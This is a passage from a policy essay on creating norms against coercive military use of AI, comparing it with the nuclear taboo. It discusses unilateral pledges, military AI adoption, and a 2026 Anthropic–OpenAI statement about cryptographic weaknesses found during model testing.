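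Scientists helped to create the nuclear taboo, and AI researchers could help to create a norm against coercion with advanced AI. McNamara points out that the nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, while AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests, which could distort their advice. A researcher at an AI company might warn freely about runaway systems but say less about how the company's largest government customer uses its products.

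McNamara also revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps urging the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it cares less than the United States, China or Russia about military advantage in AI and would benefit if the race slowed down. But Europe's example could achieve only a limited amount, because it has no lead in AI that it could refrain from using.

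A first step by the leading state would do much more. Perry's renunciation of blinding lasers was national policy that a later defence secretary could have withdrawn, but it opened the way to a treaty within six weeks. An American president could announce that the United States will not use AI to attack other countries' civilian water and electricity or to disable their nuclear command. Rivals would doubt the promise, because powerful states' promises are hard to believe, but officials later ordered to break it would at least have a policy to cite against the order.

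### What armed forces and companies are doing

Norms also grow out of what states repeatedly do, and military use of AI is advancing faster than states' declarations about it. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems to handle more information faster. The New Indian Express reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said in Geneva that AI is already used in choosing battlefield targets. In Tannenwald's account, each crisis without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify. Routine military use of AI could have the opposite effect. It does not commit anyone to coercing other states, but officers who plan every operation with AI will find it odd to treat one more use as unthinkable.

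Companies that might campaign for a norm also supply AI to governments. Amodei writes that Anthropic provides AI to the intelligence and defence communities of the United States and its democratic allies because he wants democracies to be able to resist autocracies. He suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to build military hardware privately or use their products as propaganda. Those promises would limit the companies' power, but not what a government did with a model it had bought.

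The clearest recent example of corporate caution involves cryptography, which keeps messages and payments private and lets computers check that software updates are genuine. A state that could break widely used cryptography might read a rival's secrets or, with some kinds of flaw, get its computers to accept fake updates. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

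The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

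This is real restraint, since a famous result would have brought either company prestige. But the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and have consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not say whether officials had received the methods. American physicists set a precedent in 1940, when they stopped publishing important results on nuclear fission to keep them from Germany. Their silence may have slowed Germany's work on a bomb, but it did not prevent the United States from building one.

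The episode would count as state restraint only if the government gave something up, for example by promising not to exploit the weaknesses against other countries. Neither the companies' statement nor the official comments that day included such a promise. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security". The US government also has a formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying, so keeping one would not be unusual.

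On 2 December the National Security Agency publicly called for the move to the new standards to speed up immediately. This does not look like the behaviour of a state hoarding a weapon, because foreign governments can follow the advice too, and the more of them do, the less useful the weaknesses are to American spies. But the agency also has to protect American networks that rely on the same cryptography, so self-interest would explain the warning just as well as principle.

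The scare created demand for better protection, but it did not start an argument about whether states should use AI in this way, as radioactive fallout once did about the bomb. Caputo and colleagues report that investors sold off cryptocurrencies and bought shares in cybersecurity companies, while an official assured people that they did not need to hoard food. Until other countries have switched to the new standards, their governments will have to consider that Washington may be able to exploit the weaknesses against them.
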